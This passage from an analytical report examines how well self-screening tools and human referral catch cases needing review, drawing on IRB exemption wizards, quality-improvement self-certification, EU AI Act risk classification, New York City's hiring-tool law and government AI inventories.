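None of these percentages is a sensitivity. The Association for Psychological Science's summary, which draws on a 2018 final report by Schneider and McCutcheon, doesn't separate the 50 disagreements into studies the wizard wrongly cleared and studies it wrongly held back. It also doesn't give the number of the 264 studies that the IRBs considered exempt. If that number was 214, a form that labeled every study exempt would also have agreed with the IRBs on 81% of the studies.

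Suppose, as a made-up example, that the IRBs thought 60 of the 264 studies needed review and the other 204 were exempt. In both rows below, the researchers and the IRBs disagree on 50 studies and agree on 81%.

| Invented split of the 50 disagreements | Misses | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly misses | 40 of 60 | 10 of 204 | 33% | 95% |
| Mostly excess caution | 10 of 60 | 40 of 204 | 83% | 80% |

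A university could accept the second wizard, which would send some harmless surveys to the IRB but catch most of the studies that needed review. The first would miss two thirds of the studies that needed review.

Some evidence suggests that a fair number of the real disagreements were misses. In the 10 or more cases where a university's criteria were stricter than the federal ones, the wizard had presumably cleared a study that the IRB wanted to review. The main weakness described in the summary was that the wizard did not adequately screen for sensitive information, such as possible reports of crime or substance abuse, when researchers were also collecting potentially identifiable data. That error clears studies that should have gone to a reviewer, including some where the description "just a survey" is most misleading. The partnership later revised the wizard to address both this problem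 and the confusion over definitions. But the 23 misunderstandings could have been errors in either direction, and neither they nor the stricter criteria explain the other 17 or so disagreements.

The pilot also seems to have left out much of the temptation that worries OHRP. Temple University's *IRB Wizard* gives instructions for investigators in a demonstration of the partnership's wizard. The page is undated, so it may refer to the pilot or to a later round. Investigators at Temple filled in the wizard, received an "unofficial determination", and copied a response number into their usual IRB application. An "exempt" result did not let them start any sooner. If the pilot worked the same way elsewhere, its investigators had little to gain from slanting their answers, and the 81% reflects honest misunderstanding more than self-interest.

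Investigators might be less accurate than in the pilot when their decisions count, because finding a study exempt saves them weeks. They might also be somewhat more accurate, because people filling in an extra form for someone else's trial, with no consequences attached, may not read the questions carefully. The first effect seems more likely to produce misses, but the pilot can't show how large either effect is.

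### Wisconsin's tool for quality-improvement projects

The health sciences IRB at the University of Wisconsin–Madison has also tried self-determination, with people who knew much less about the regulations. Hospital staff and others kept asking the IRB whether their quality-improvement projects counted as human-subjects research. Such projects typically try to improve local services, and they fall outside the Common Rule if they aren't designed to produce generalizable knowledge. Answering these requests took one full-time reviewer, according to *Self-certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research* (2017), and many of the answers were straightforward.

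Gretchen Anding, the IRB's assistant director, built the replacement, a structured decision tree, from a chart her office already had comparing the features of research and quality improvement and from the questions its staff asked project leaders in conversation. She sent it out for feedback and discussed it several times with the university's lawyers. The office piloted and released it in 2013. People with simple projects could now certify for themselves that they didn't need the IRB, and those with complicated ones could still ask for help.

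Formal submissions fell by 30% in the first year and by another 30% in the second. The total drop was 51% if the second figure is relative to the first year's lower total, or 60% if it is relative to the original total. The office spent the freed time on exemptions and expedited reviews. Critics of over-review have this benefit in mind, and it was evidently large.

The drop in submissions doesn't show that the tool sorted projects correctly, because a tool that cleared every project would have reduced submissions even more. The account's evidence on accuracy is Anding's impression that most people use the tool appropriately, and a few cases in which people certified projects as quality improvement that were really research. Another office stopped those projects and sent them back to the IRB, whose staff looked for the question that had misled the person and used what they found to improve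 the tool.

Those few misses are known only because someone happened to notice them. The account describes no check on a sample of the projects that people had certified as exempt and then carried out. If a project needed no money, contract or data from another office, nobody else might have been in a position to notice a mistake, so the true number of misses could be slightly higher than the known number or many times higher.

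Wisconsin's users are more like the sales manager than the pilot's investigators are. Anding says the people behind these requests were unfamiliar with the IRB's electronic system and had never submitted anything. They were also deciding whether the rules applied to them at all, which is closer to noticing that an AI tool is on the high-risk list than to finding an exemption for it. Wisconsin is therefore the closest match in both people and task, although its measurement is the weakest.

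The Medical University of South Carolina has a similar tool, the *QI/Program Evaluation Self-Certification Tool*. One question is essentially whether the project is limited to local activities or several sites are doing the same thing, since results from many sites are more likely to be generalizable. If several sites are involved, the user can't rely on the tool alone and may need IRB review. A nurse can answer that question far more reliably than "is this designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge?", although a project at one hospital can still be research. The 2026 review *Modernizing the Institutional Review Board Process for Implementation Science* warns that such tools are not standardised, that their categories remain subjective, and that a project that meets a checklist's criteria for quality improvement may still fail the IRB's formal evaluation.

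### Self-determination without a second test

Universities have let researchers decide anyway, in different ways. At Michigan, the lead investigator on some exempt studies can issue a determination letter that the application system generates from the answers entered. The IRB does not review these letters, and the university makes the study team responsible for describing the study accurately. Investigators who have doubts are supposed to send the study to the IRB, but this can catch only the errors they suspect.

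UC Irvine's *Exempt Self-Determination & UROP* explains that the university lets researchers decide for themselves whether a study is exempt, but only in certain categories. The university excludes surveys and interviews that require limited IRB review, where disclosing the answers could put participants at risk. This exclusion covers roughly the kind of study that the pilot's wizard missed, provided that the investigator recognises it. UC Irvine also routinely monitors self-determined studies. Iowa State University has its own wizard, with checks on the results.

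No later evaluation appears to have replaced the pilot's numbers. The Association for Psychological Science reported that a comparison of the revised wizard with human reviewers was in progress, but its results appear to be unpublished as of early December 2026. Nobody appears to have released a sensitivity figure for Michigan's or Irvine's procedure either.

The University of Oregon took a more cautious route after the rule changed. According to its *Exempt Review Changes*, which cites OHRP's recommendation, investigators first assess their own studies with a short tool, and staff then verify that the studies qualify. This saves less time than letting investigators start at once, but the office gets a second judgment, from someone who knows the categories, on each study that an investigator believed exempt. Where the two judgments differ, Michigan's procedure would have wrongly let the study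 through.

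## How reliable is the expert answer that screeners are judged against?

In the wizard pilot, the university's IRB supplied the answers that counted as correct. In another study, researchers checked IRB decisions against federal criteria. They agreed with nearly all decisions to hold a full board review, but with only three quarters of decisions to exempt a study. Expert answers seem least reliable near the line between review and no review, where screeners most need them.

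### IRB decisions checked against the federal charts

*Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards* (Hall, Feske and colleagues, 2020) used OHRP's decision charts to work out which level of review each of 313 protocols needed, all of which IRBs had already approved. The last column below is calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Level the IRB had used | Protocols | Agreement with the charts | Mismatches |
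|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | 140 | 97.8% | about 3 |
| Expedited | 113 | 93.8% | 7 |
| Exempt | 60 | 75% | 15 |

Ten of the 60 exempt protocols needed IRB review, six expedited and four by the full board. The other five mismatches were presumably projects outside the rules, since that is the only outcome below "exempt". Those five would be harmless, but Hall and colleagues point out that running non-exempt research without prior approval is serious noncompliance.

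Ten out of 60 exemptions is 16.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 28%. Even at the low end, roughly one exemption in eleven would be wrong. Agreement across all 313 protocols was higher, at 92%, because most of them had gone through review levels where IRBs and charts rarely differed.

Part of this pattern arises because full-board review is the highest level, so a study at that level can't get too little review, while an exempt study may have needed either of the two higher levels. Investigators also generally want the least oversight, according to Christine DeLussey, the Philadelphia IRB supervisor whom Young interviewed. She said that about 10% of studies might come in as exempt without qualifying. Erica Heath, a retired IRB director in the same article, doesn't think people are trying to get away with anything and says the definitions are difficult.

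Exemption decisions also involve fewer people than full-board reviews. According to *Exempt Research*, guidance for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, the IRB chair or one experienced member generally decides, though trained staff may also do so.

The charts aren't a perfect standard either. OHRP cautions in its *Human Subject Regulations Decision Charts* that they are generalisations and may not be specific enough for particular situations. In some of the ten cases, the IRB may have known relevant facts that the charts don't cover.

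This makes the pilot's 81% harder to interpret, because its wizard closely followed OHRP's charts. A wizard that applied them flawlessly would have disagreed with the IRBs in Hall and colleagues' study on a quarter of the protocols they had exempted, and those disagreements would have counted as the wizard's errors. But in at least ten of the pilot's disagreements, the IRB was stricter than the federal rules, whereas the IRBs in Hall and colleagues' study were too lenient ten times. It's therefore unclear whether a better reference standard would raise or lower the 81%.

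### One protocol at 14 hospitals

*Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) followed one study through 14 US hospitals. In that study, nurses used pocket cards to record operational failures during ten shifts. The research network running the study gave every hospital the same protocol and prefilled template IRB forms.

Twelve hospitals obtained approval through expedited review and two through the full board. One of the twelve accepted the approval of the coordinating university's IRB in San Antonio, which had also used expedited review. The other 13 hospitals' IRBs and San Antonio's make 14 separate IRBs, of which 12 used expedited review and two used the full board. Two of these IRBs picked at random would differ on the type of review about one time in four. Twelve hospitals required a signed consent form and two accepted verbal consent, according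 to the text and the hospital-by-hospital table (the abstract gives 11 instead of 12).

This disagreement is mild for screening, because every IRB thought the study needed some review, so a screener who escalated it would have been right at every one. The template forms probably made the IRBs agree more than they would have if each hospital had written its own application.

Experts disagreed about whether a project to reduce catheter infections in Michigan's intensive care units needed review at all. The IRB at Johns Hopkins, where the project originated, had declared it exempt. *Survey shows QI projects do get some oversight* recounts that OHRP initially ruled that the IRBs at all the participating hospitals should have reviewed it and that patients should have given consent, although the project eventually continued. A screener who cleared the project would have agreed with the Hopkins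 IRB but missed a case under OHRP's initial ruling.

### Research or quality improvement?

The Michigan dispute concerned the line between research and quality improvement, which Wisconsin's self-certification tool also had to draw. In *The role of the institutional review board in quality improvement*, Lindenauer, Benjamin and colleagues (2002) presented six scenarios, each involving a guideline for treating heart attacks, to quality officers and IRB chairs at large US teaching hospitals and to editors of medical journals. In one scenario, a hospital adopted a national society's guideline and measured the effects by reading charts and telephoning patients.

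| Group | Said this scenario needed IRB review |
|---|---|
| Journal editors | 25 of 38 (66%) |
| IRB chairs | 44 of 94 (47%) |
| Quality officers | 20 of 100 (20%) |

IRB chairs would normally supply the reference standard, but they split almost evenly, so two chairs picked at random would agree only about half the time. Quality officers have less authority over the question but gave more consistent answers. Two of them picked at random would agree about two thirds of the time.

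That doesn't make the officers right. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, argues that IRBs should at least decide similar studies consistently unless they can explain the difference. But he notes that there is no benchmark for consistency, and he finds wrongly consistent decisions as troubling as arbitrary ones.

Even within the same hospital, the officer and the chair agreed only 44% to 52% of the time on three of the six scenarios. Officers were less likely than chairs to want review in five of the six. Since quality staff often decide whether the IRB hears about a project, this difference would tend to lead to missed cases. Lindenauer later warned, in *Many quality improvement studies are research needing IRB review*, that a significant number of such studies may be under way without the IRB's knowledge. The survey used hypothetical cases and is more than twenty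 years old, so the percentages may have shifted since then.

### AI systems that experts couldn't place

Nobody has run an equivalent survey on AI systems, but one early exercise suggests how many would be contentious. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, developed a classification method with several partner companies and applied it to 106 systems used in ordinary company departments (*Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, 2023). It rated 19 systems high-risk, 44 low-risk and one possibly prohibited. It could not clearly classify the other 42 (40%), so the high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%.

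The share of unclear systems varied by field. In human resources, nine of ten systems were high-risk and one was unclear, while in accounting and finance seven of ten were unclear. A screener could therefore fairly be tested on the sales manager's applicant-ranking software, but not on many finance tools.

Some of the difficulties were legal. If the law requires a bank to look for money laundering, is the bank's detection software working "on behalf of" a public authority? Does software that recommends a task to an employee allocate that task? Can a system that predicts when a machine will fail be a safety component if it isn't part of the machine?

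The 40% figure is probably on the high side for today's law. appliedAI worked from drafts of the AI Act and was campaigning for clearer rules. Its discussions with EU institutions also suggested that most of the unclear systems could be low-risk. The figure doesn't measure disagreement between lawyers either. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*, a lack of information about some systems contributed to the unclear results.

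The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), a larger study of the adopted Act, covered 628 German startups and left 69 of them (11%) unclassified. The drop from 40% doesn't show that the law has become clearer, because the systems were different and the reviewers left out the Article 6(3) exemptions, which are a likely source of disagreement. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out that Article 6(3) requires a concrete risk assessment but gives no general criteria for it, and that the EU has published no method for calculating risk. They warn that providers who choose their own method could use it to place systems in too low a class.

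Many of the 2026 difficulties came from missing facts. Battery-monitoring software may be high-risk if it performs a safety function, but it was unclear from the startup's website whether it did. Shift-planning software may be low-risk if it relies on expected customer numbers but high-risk if it relies on employees' characteristics. A screener can often settle such cases by asking the vendor, but more information won't settle what "on behalf of" means.

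Legal experts have shown moderate agreement on related tasks. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts judged whether each excerpt of technical documentation complied with the AI Act. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651, just below the 0.67 threshold. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 of the Act's requirements into three kinds and reached 0.69 on Fleiss' kappa, which also discounts chance agreement. The lawyers in Hanif and colleagues' experiment, who classified actual systems, reached at most 0.51.

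As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of how far lawyers agree on risk classes since the Commission released its draft guidelines in May. *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) notes that the guidelines' list of examples is non-exhaustive. The list will therefore probably increase agreement among lawyers more for systems that resemble an example than for other systems.

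### How a faulty reference standard distorts a score

Suppose the invented company from earlier, where 10 of 200 projects are truly high-risk, has a perfect screener who escalates exactly those 10. The lawyer who scores her recognises nine of them and wrongly labels six of the other 190 projects as high-risk. His list therefore has 15 projects, of which she escalated only nine. Her measured sensitivity is 60%, the same as for the earlier screener who really did miss four in ten.

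The lawyer was right about 193 of the 200 projects, or 96.5%. The six projects he wrongly labeled high-risk cause most of the error in her score, because high-risk uses are rare and a few false ones make up a large part of the list he scores her against.

Suppose instead that the lawyer and the screener both believe a tool can't be high-risk if a person makes the final decision. Four of the 10 high-risk projects are tools of this kind, so both clear those four and escalate the other six. Measured against the lawyer's answers, the screener's sensitivity is 100%, but her true sensitivity is 60%.

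The expert's errors usually make a good screener look worse if they are independent of the screener's, but they make a poor screener look better if both people make the same ones. It's impossible to tell from the score alone which has happened. Shared errors are especially likely if the lawyer trained the screener or judges the project from the same form. A lawyer who reads only that the applicant-ranking software is a "productivity aid" may clear it too. The Veterans Affairs guidance on exemptions sensibly requires the study materials to corroborate what the investigator wrote on the checklist. For AI projects, the vendor's documentation could be used to check the form in the same way.

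The appliedAI Institute's 2026 study shows how hard such a score can be to interpret. A group of language models labeled the startups' products, and two reviewers then checked the labels. The institute reports an accuracy of 89.6%, which leaves out the 69 unclassified startups. The reviewers overruled 58 of the 559 remaining labels. They moved 55 startups out of the high-risk class and none into it, so by the reviewers' standard the models missed no high-risk startups. The models may have been cautious, but the reviewers had already seen each label, and a reviewer who starts from "low-risk" has little reason to look for a high-risk use. The institute says it chose a light method because the study was exploratory.

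### Better ways to score a screener

A panel of experts can reduce independent errors. In *Which clinical research questions are the most important?*, clinicians, researchers and consumer advocates rated research proposals. For importance to stakeholders, single raters had a reliability of 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while randomly formed "committees" had a reliability of 0.82. If three lawyers like the fallible one above each labelled the 200 projects and the majority decided, the expected number of wrong additions would fall from six to less than one, and the perfect screener's measured sensitivity would rise from 60% to about 95%.

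That calculation assumes the lawyers err independently. Three lawyers who all treat the presence of a human decision-maker as decisive would still score the flawed screener at 100%. Discussion can even create a shared standard like this. *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies* cautions that high agreement within one group of raters doesn't mean another group would reach the same ratings. It therefore makes sense for panel members to record their answers before they talk or see the screener's decision, and for at least one to come from outside the organisation.

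Some cases will stay unresolved however many experts review them, and a panel should be able to label those "unclear". The organisation must then decide how to count them. appliedAI's 106 systems show how much this choice matters. Suppose two screeners both escalate the 20 systems rated high-risk or possibly prohibited and clear the 44 rated low-risk. The cautious screener escalates all 42 unclear systems, while the bold one clears them.

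| How the 42 unclear systems count | Cautious screener | Bold screener |
|---|---|---|
| As low-risk | Sensitivity 100%, specificity 51% | Sensitivity 100%, specificity 100% |
| As high-risk | Sensitivity 100%, specificity 100% | Sensitivity 32%, specificity 100% |
| Left out | Sensitivity 100%, specificity 100% | Sensitivity 100%, specificity 100% |
| As deserving expert attention | Sensitivity 100%, specificity 100% | Sensitivity 32%, specificity 100% |

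Leaving out the unclear systems gives both screeners a perfect score, even though they treated 42 systems in opposite ways. Counting the unclear systems as low-risk penalises the cautious screener for referring systems that a specialist working group couldn't classify.

The last row changes the question put to the expert from "is this high-risk?" to "should this have come to me?" This produces the same numbers as counting the unclear systems as high-risk, without treating the law as settled. It also suits the screener's job better, since she has to recognise when a lawyer is needed rather than predict the lawyer's conclusion. On the heart-attack guideline, IRB chairs voted 50 to 44 against requiring review. If the majority view were used as the correct answer, referring that project would count as a false alarm, even though nearly half the chairs would have wanted to see it.

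With this way of scoring, an expert who wants to see everything would make sending too many cases look like good screening. The cautious screener sends the expert 62 of the 106 systems, which few legal departments could handle. An organisation can shrink the unclear group by getting missing facts from vendors before it scores the screeners. It should also report sensitivity separately for the clearly high-risk cases, because clearing the applicant-ranking software is a worse mistake than clearing a finance tool that even lawyers can't classify.

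## What happens when people choose for themselves whether to refer a case?

A screener can only catch a high-risk use that somebody brings to him. Hanif and colleagues handed each participant a case to classify, and the researchers in the wizard pilot had already opened the form. Neither study could count the projects that never reach a form, perhaps because the sales manager put the subscription on a company card, or because she read the AI policy and decided that it didn't cover a productivity aid. Those projects are misses too:

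overall sensitivity = share of high-risk uses that reach the screen × sensitivity of the screen

Take the invented company with 10 high-risk projects a year, whose screeners catch 60% of the ones they see. If only seven of the 10 reach them, the company catches about four (42%). Training the screeners until they caught 90% would raise the overall figure to 63%. Getting every project to the existing screeners would raise it to 60%, which is nearly as good and may be easier. (This assumes that unreported projects are no harder to recognise than reported ones.)

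Nobody appears to have measured the first factor inside a company. The closest evidence on AI comes from a city law that lets employers judge whether it applies to them, and from government bodies that report their own AI systems.

### New York's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use an automated tool to screen job candidates to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of it, and notify candidates. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other factors.

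The sales manager's software would therefore fall under the law if her recruiters gave the ranking more weight than anything else, but not if they treated it as one factor among several. Two employers using identical software could have different duties. Each decides for itself whether the law applies, and doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked for the audit reports and notices that the law should have produced. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students, trained to search as job seekers would, checked 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. Most of the employers were firms that hire Cornell graduates. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report (5%) and 12 had posted a notice (4%).

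Wright and colleagues list seven reasons why a student might find nothing, so we can't conclude that 95% of these employers broke the law. The right-hand column below shows how the law's requirements apply to each reason.

| Why the student found nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but hasn't heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
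| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if that decision is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to limit legal risk | Yes |
| It sends the notice to applicants by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the audit summary must be conspicuous |

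The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can confirm that some employers comply but can't tell whether the rest are violating the law, because the number of employers using a covered tool is unknown. If 20 of the 267 employers used one, the 14 audit reports would mean that 70% of those 20 had posted a report. If 200 did, the figure would be 7%. A later search, described in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), has the same limitation. By early November 2024 it had found reports covering 116 bias audits, but audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

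Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Many of them may have been right, and 26 replies can't represent all 391 employers. But several companies had posted statements saying that they don't rely solely on automated tools, which isn't enough to exempt them from the law. The sales manager who answered "no" on the intake form made much the same mistake. One employer posted a full bias audit anyway, under a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

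Employers also have a reason to decide that the rule doesn't cover their tool. A published audit that shows unequal selection rates could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit can cost more than the city's fines. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. So at least some of the employers who posted no audit understood the rule, and clearer questions wouldn't change what they do.

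### An enforcer that waited for complaints

Even if employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, an active regulator could correct their mistakes. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In an audit published in December 2025, the Comptroller called the system ineffective.

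*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department depended mostly on complaints and received very few. That isn't surprising, since rejected applicants seldom know that software ranked them. Those who did suspect it would have struggled to report it, because 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department.

The department had also reviewed the bias audits that 32 companies had posted, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff went through the same material and found at least 17 potential ones. These are potential violations, and a company could account for more than one, so the numbers don't give the department a sensitivity of 1 in 17. They do suggest that its reviewers missed most of what a more careful reader would have queried. The department could have asked the city's technology office whether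 a tool was covered, but DLA Piper and Cunningham and Witt both report that it made little or no use of this help. (Schnitzer and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale, when only 9% of the employees using their tool alone opened the expert's contact details.)

Even a perfect review of posted audits would have covered only employers that had already decided the law applied to them. To find the others, an enforcer needs leads that don't depend on the employer. The Comptroller's staff looked for such leads by searching federal cases and complaints for companies that hadn't disclosed a tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

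The department accepted most of the audit's recommendations, and enforcement may now be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the department has more money and staff under a new commissioner, who can issue subpoenas. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Wright and colleagues had said the hiring law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, so it's not clear how far those subpoenas will reach employers that have posted nothing.

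### Governments that list their own AI

Public bodies have less to fear from lawsuits over a published list, but their lists are incomplete too. The largest check of this kind is *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), a report by the Dutch national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer). It asked 70 government organisations to list every AI system they were using or testing, or had tried in the past five years. They named 433, of which 22 (5%) were in the government's public algorithm register. The rules didn't yet require most of the others to be registered, so the 5% is better evidence of how little an outsider could see than of organisations breaking the rules.

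The figures on risk are more worrying. The organisations had 287 systems in use or under test:

| | Systems | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|
| Had assessed the risks | 132 | 46% |
| Had not | 81 | 28% |
| Didn't know whether anyone had | 74 | 26% |

The reasons some gave were that the system was still a pilot, that it used only public information, or that it processed no personal data. The first is reasonable if someone does the assessment before launch. People who gave the other two confused privacy law with the AI Act, under which software that controls part of a power grid can be high-risk even if it processes no personal data.

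The organisations themselves classed 30 of the 287 systems as high-risk, 60 as limited risk and 155 as minimal risk, and couldn't say for the other 42. About a third of the systems they rated high-risk had no risk assessment, so even a correct classification didn't reliably lead to a closer look. Three organisations put fingerprint-matching systems in three different classes, which could all be right if they used the systems for different purposes. Another organisation said it had provisionally classed simple AI, and AI without external effects, as minimal risk, and advanced image and text processing as limited risk. The AI Act classifies systems mainly by what they are for, so that method would miss a simple program that ranks job applicants.

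The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) warns that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, because doing so spares them the EU AI Act's strict requirements. Nobody checked the organisations' answers, so the report doesn't show how often this incentive changed a classification. The US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) is worried about the same conflict of interest when researchers exempt their own studies from review.

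In the United States, federal agencies must publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that five agencies had given comprehensive information for fiscal year 2022, while 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Two had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. Newer audits have found more important gaps. In March 2026, GAO reported that the Internal Revenue Service's inventory left out several AI-enabled tools that the agency had contracted for to help build criminal cases, so a reviewer working from that inventory would have missed some of the uses most worth reviewing.

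The Small Business Administration had no public AI inventory until March 2026, when it listed seven uses, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that agency officials believed from 2021 to 2023 that they had no AI uses to report. They may have been right, given that all seven uses were still at an early stage. But because the agency had published nothing, outsiders could not tell whether it had no uses or had forgotten to report them.

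A follow-up by the State Comptroller found that, as of April 2026, New York City's government also relied on agencies to report their own AI tools and still had no complete inventory of them. The city carried out some risk assessments only on a "consultative or voluntary basis", according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools, which is progress but doesn't show how many are still missing.

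### A register of claimed exemptions

The AI Act also lets the provider of a system on the Annex III list decide whether Article 6(3) exempts the system, even though an exemption spares the provider most of the cost of compliance. To discourage unjustified exemptions, the Act requires the provider to document its assessment and register the exempted system in an EU database.

The European Commission proposed dropping the registration duty in its plan to simplify the Act, but lawmakers kept it. In Regulation 2026/1744, the European Union calls registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability." According to the adopted text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation leaves Articles 6(4) and 49(2), which create the duty, unchanged. It only shortens the entry a provider must make, by removing the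 short summary of why the system isn't high-risk and the list of member states where it is available.

The first deletion removes useful detail. A provider still has to name the exemption condition it relies on, so the public will see, for instance, that a company considers its tool "preparatory", but not why. National authorities will also have less information when they choose which full assessments to request.

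Still, this is better than New York's position, because a provider that claims an exemption has to register the claim. If a screener looks up the sales manager's software and finds it registered as exempt, the provider has in effect admitted that the tool is on the high-risk list, which is a good reason to send it to a lawyer. The lawyer would probably reject the exemption, because the software profiles applicants. Screeners can't count on this check until the rules for listed uses start to apply in December 2027.

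However, the register omits any system whose provider never notices that it is on the Annex III list, or decides that it isn't. If the screener finds no entry, the tool may be harmless, or the vendor may have made the same mistake as the sales manager, so an empty search result shouldn't count as clearance.

### Optional flags and compulsory statements in AI research

AI researchers have tried both optional and compulsory referral for ethics review. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, let its technical reviewers flag papers for ethics review if something troubled them. Of more than 9,000 submissions, 13 got an ethics review, and the programme chairs rejected four of those on ethical grounds. The count was low partly because the conference reserved ethics review for papers it might otherwise have accepted. The next year, with more guidance and more ethics reviewers, the number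 of flagged papers rose to more than 200. Research ethics is unlikely to have worsened that much in a year, so the number of flags seems to depend heavily on what the conference tells its reviewers to look for.

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review was compulsory for teams that had won grants from a large AI programme at the university. Bernstein and colleagues (2021) describe its first year with the programme in *Ethics and Society Review*. Each team wrote a statement about the risks its project posed to society and how it would reduce them. A panel of faculty from several disciplines read every statement, and the university released no money until the panel was satisfied. The panel reviewed 41 projects, sent 10 of the 35 smaller ones back for another round, and eventually approved them all.

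The panel raised concerns about more than a quarter of the smaller projects, while NeurIPS gave an ethics review to about one submission in 700. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the threshold for asking a team to think harder about its training data is much lower than the threshold at a conference that may reject a finished paper. Neither process has a reference standard, so nobody knows how many troubling papers the NeurIPS reviewers failed to flag, or whether another Stanford panel would have sent back the same 10 projects.

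In a survey, 58% of the researchers said Stanford's process had influenced the design of their project, and all respondents were willing to go through it again. They may have been polite about a body that controls their funding, and the sample is small enough that the 58% could be off by about 20 points either way. Even so, many reported changing a project they might never have thought to refer.

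### When staff don't call the emergency team

Staff can fail to refer a case even when the criteria are clear and delay is dangerous. Many hospitals have a medical emergency team that any ward nurse or doctor may call when a patient meets written criteria, such as a pulse or breathing rate outside set limits. These escalation triggers are very clear, since a nurse can read most of them off a monitor.

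Hillman and colleagues (2005), in *Introduction of the Medical Emergency Team (MET) System*, randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals either to introduce a medical emergency team or to carry on as before. Hospitals with the new teams had 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. But among patients who met the criteria for calling the team and later went to intensive care unexpectedly, staff had called it for only 30%. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive-care admissions was about the same in both groups.

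The other 70% of these patients did reach intensive care, so somebody had noticed that they were ill and they weren't necessarily neglected. Ward staff may have preferred to call their own doctors, much as a sales manager might ask a friend in IT about her new software instead of sending the form to legal. Still, the trial suggests that a well-worded trigger may not work by itself. The ward staff had training, objective criteria and a patient in front of them, while the sales manager has a form about a law she may never have read.

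### What compulsory referral gains and costs

Making referral compulsory may not be enough. Local Law 144 and the federal inventory rules were both compulsory, and people still decided they had nothing to report. Stanford's process, by contrast, withheld funding from researchers who skipped it. For software, the equivalent is a purchasing system that won't issue an order until the AI form is complete, even for buyers who are sure the rule doesn't apply to them.

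In the invented company, suppose staff choose to submit 60 of the year's 200 projects, including seven of the 10 high-risk ones. The screeners perform equally well in both columns:

| | Optional form | Compulsory form |
|---|---|---|
| Forms completed | 60 | 200 |
| High-risk projects among them | 7 | 10 |
| High-risk projects escalated | about 4 | 6 |
| False alarms | about 3 | 10 |

The compulsory form catches about two more high-risk projects a year, but the lawyer gets seven more false alarms and staff fill in 140 more forms, which would take 35 hours at 15 minutes each. That seems worthwhile for one company, but it may not be for a university with thousands of small projects. Most of the extra forms are for harmless projects, because people choosing for themselves had already held back many that obviously didn't need review. Having a panel read every case, as Stanford does, would take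 far more expert time but would also eliminate the screener's misses.

The company also gets a record of every case that people declared out of scope, so a lawyer can reopen those cases later. When every project must have a form, a missing form is a breach that anyone can spot. New York's regulator has no comparable record.

Some drawbacks aren't in the table. People who fill in a form for every trivial purchase will soon learn which answers get it through fastest, and a few will find ways to buy software without an order. A purchasing gate also doesn't cover tools the company already owns, even if an update adds a ranking feature to one of them. One Dutch government organisation told the auditors that its ordinary IT systems increasingly contain AI components, so it could easily acquire AI without knowing.

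## How should the questions be worded and ordered?

The best-supported advice is to ask staff about facts they can see for themselves, such as what the software produces. Even that support is indirect, because nobody appears to have given staff two versions of an AI screening form and compared how many cases each missed. The case for the other design choices rests on misreadings that researchers happened to observe, the practice of research offices, or reasoning alone.

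### Facts instead of legal conclusions

In the exemption wizard's pilot, many investigators seemed to have trouble with the terms "research" and "human subject". This is the best evidence against putting legal terms in questions, although the pilot didn't test plainer wording.

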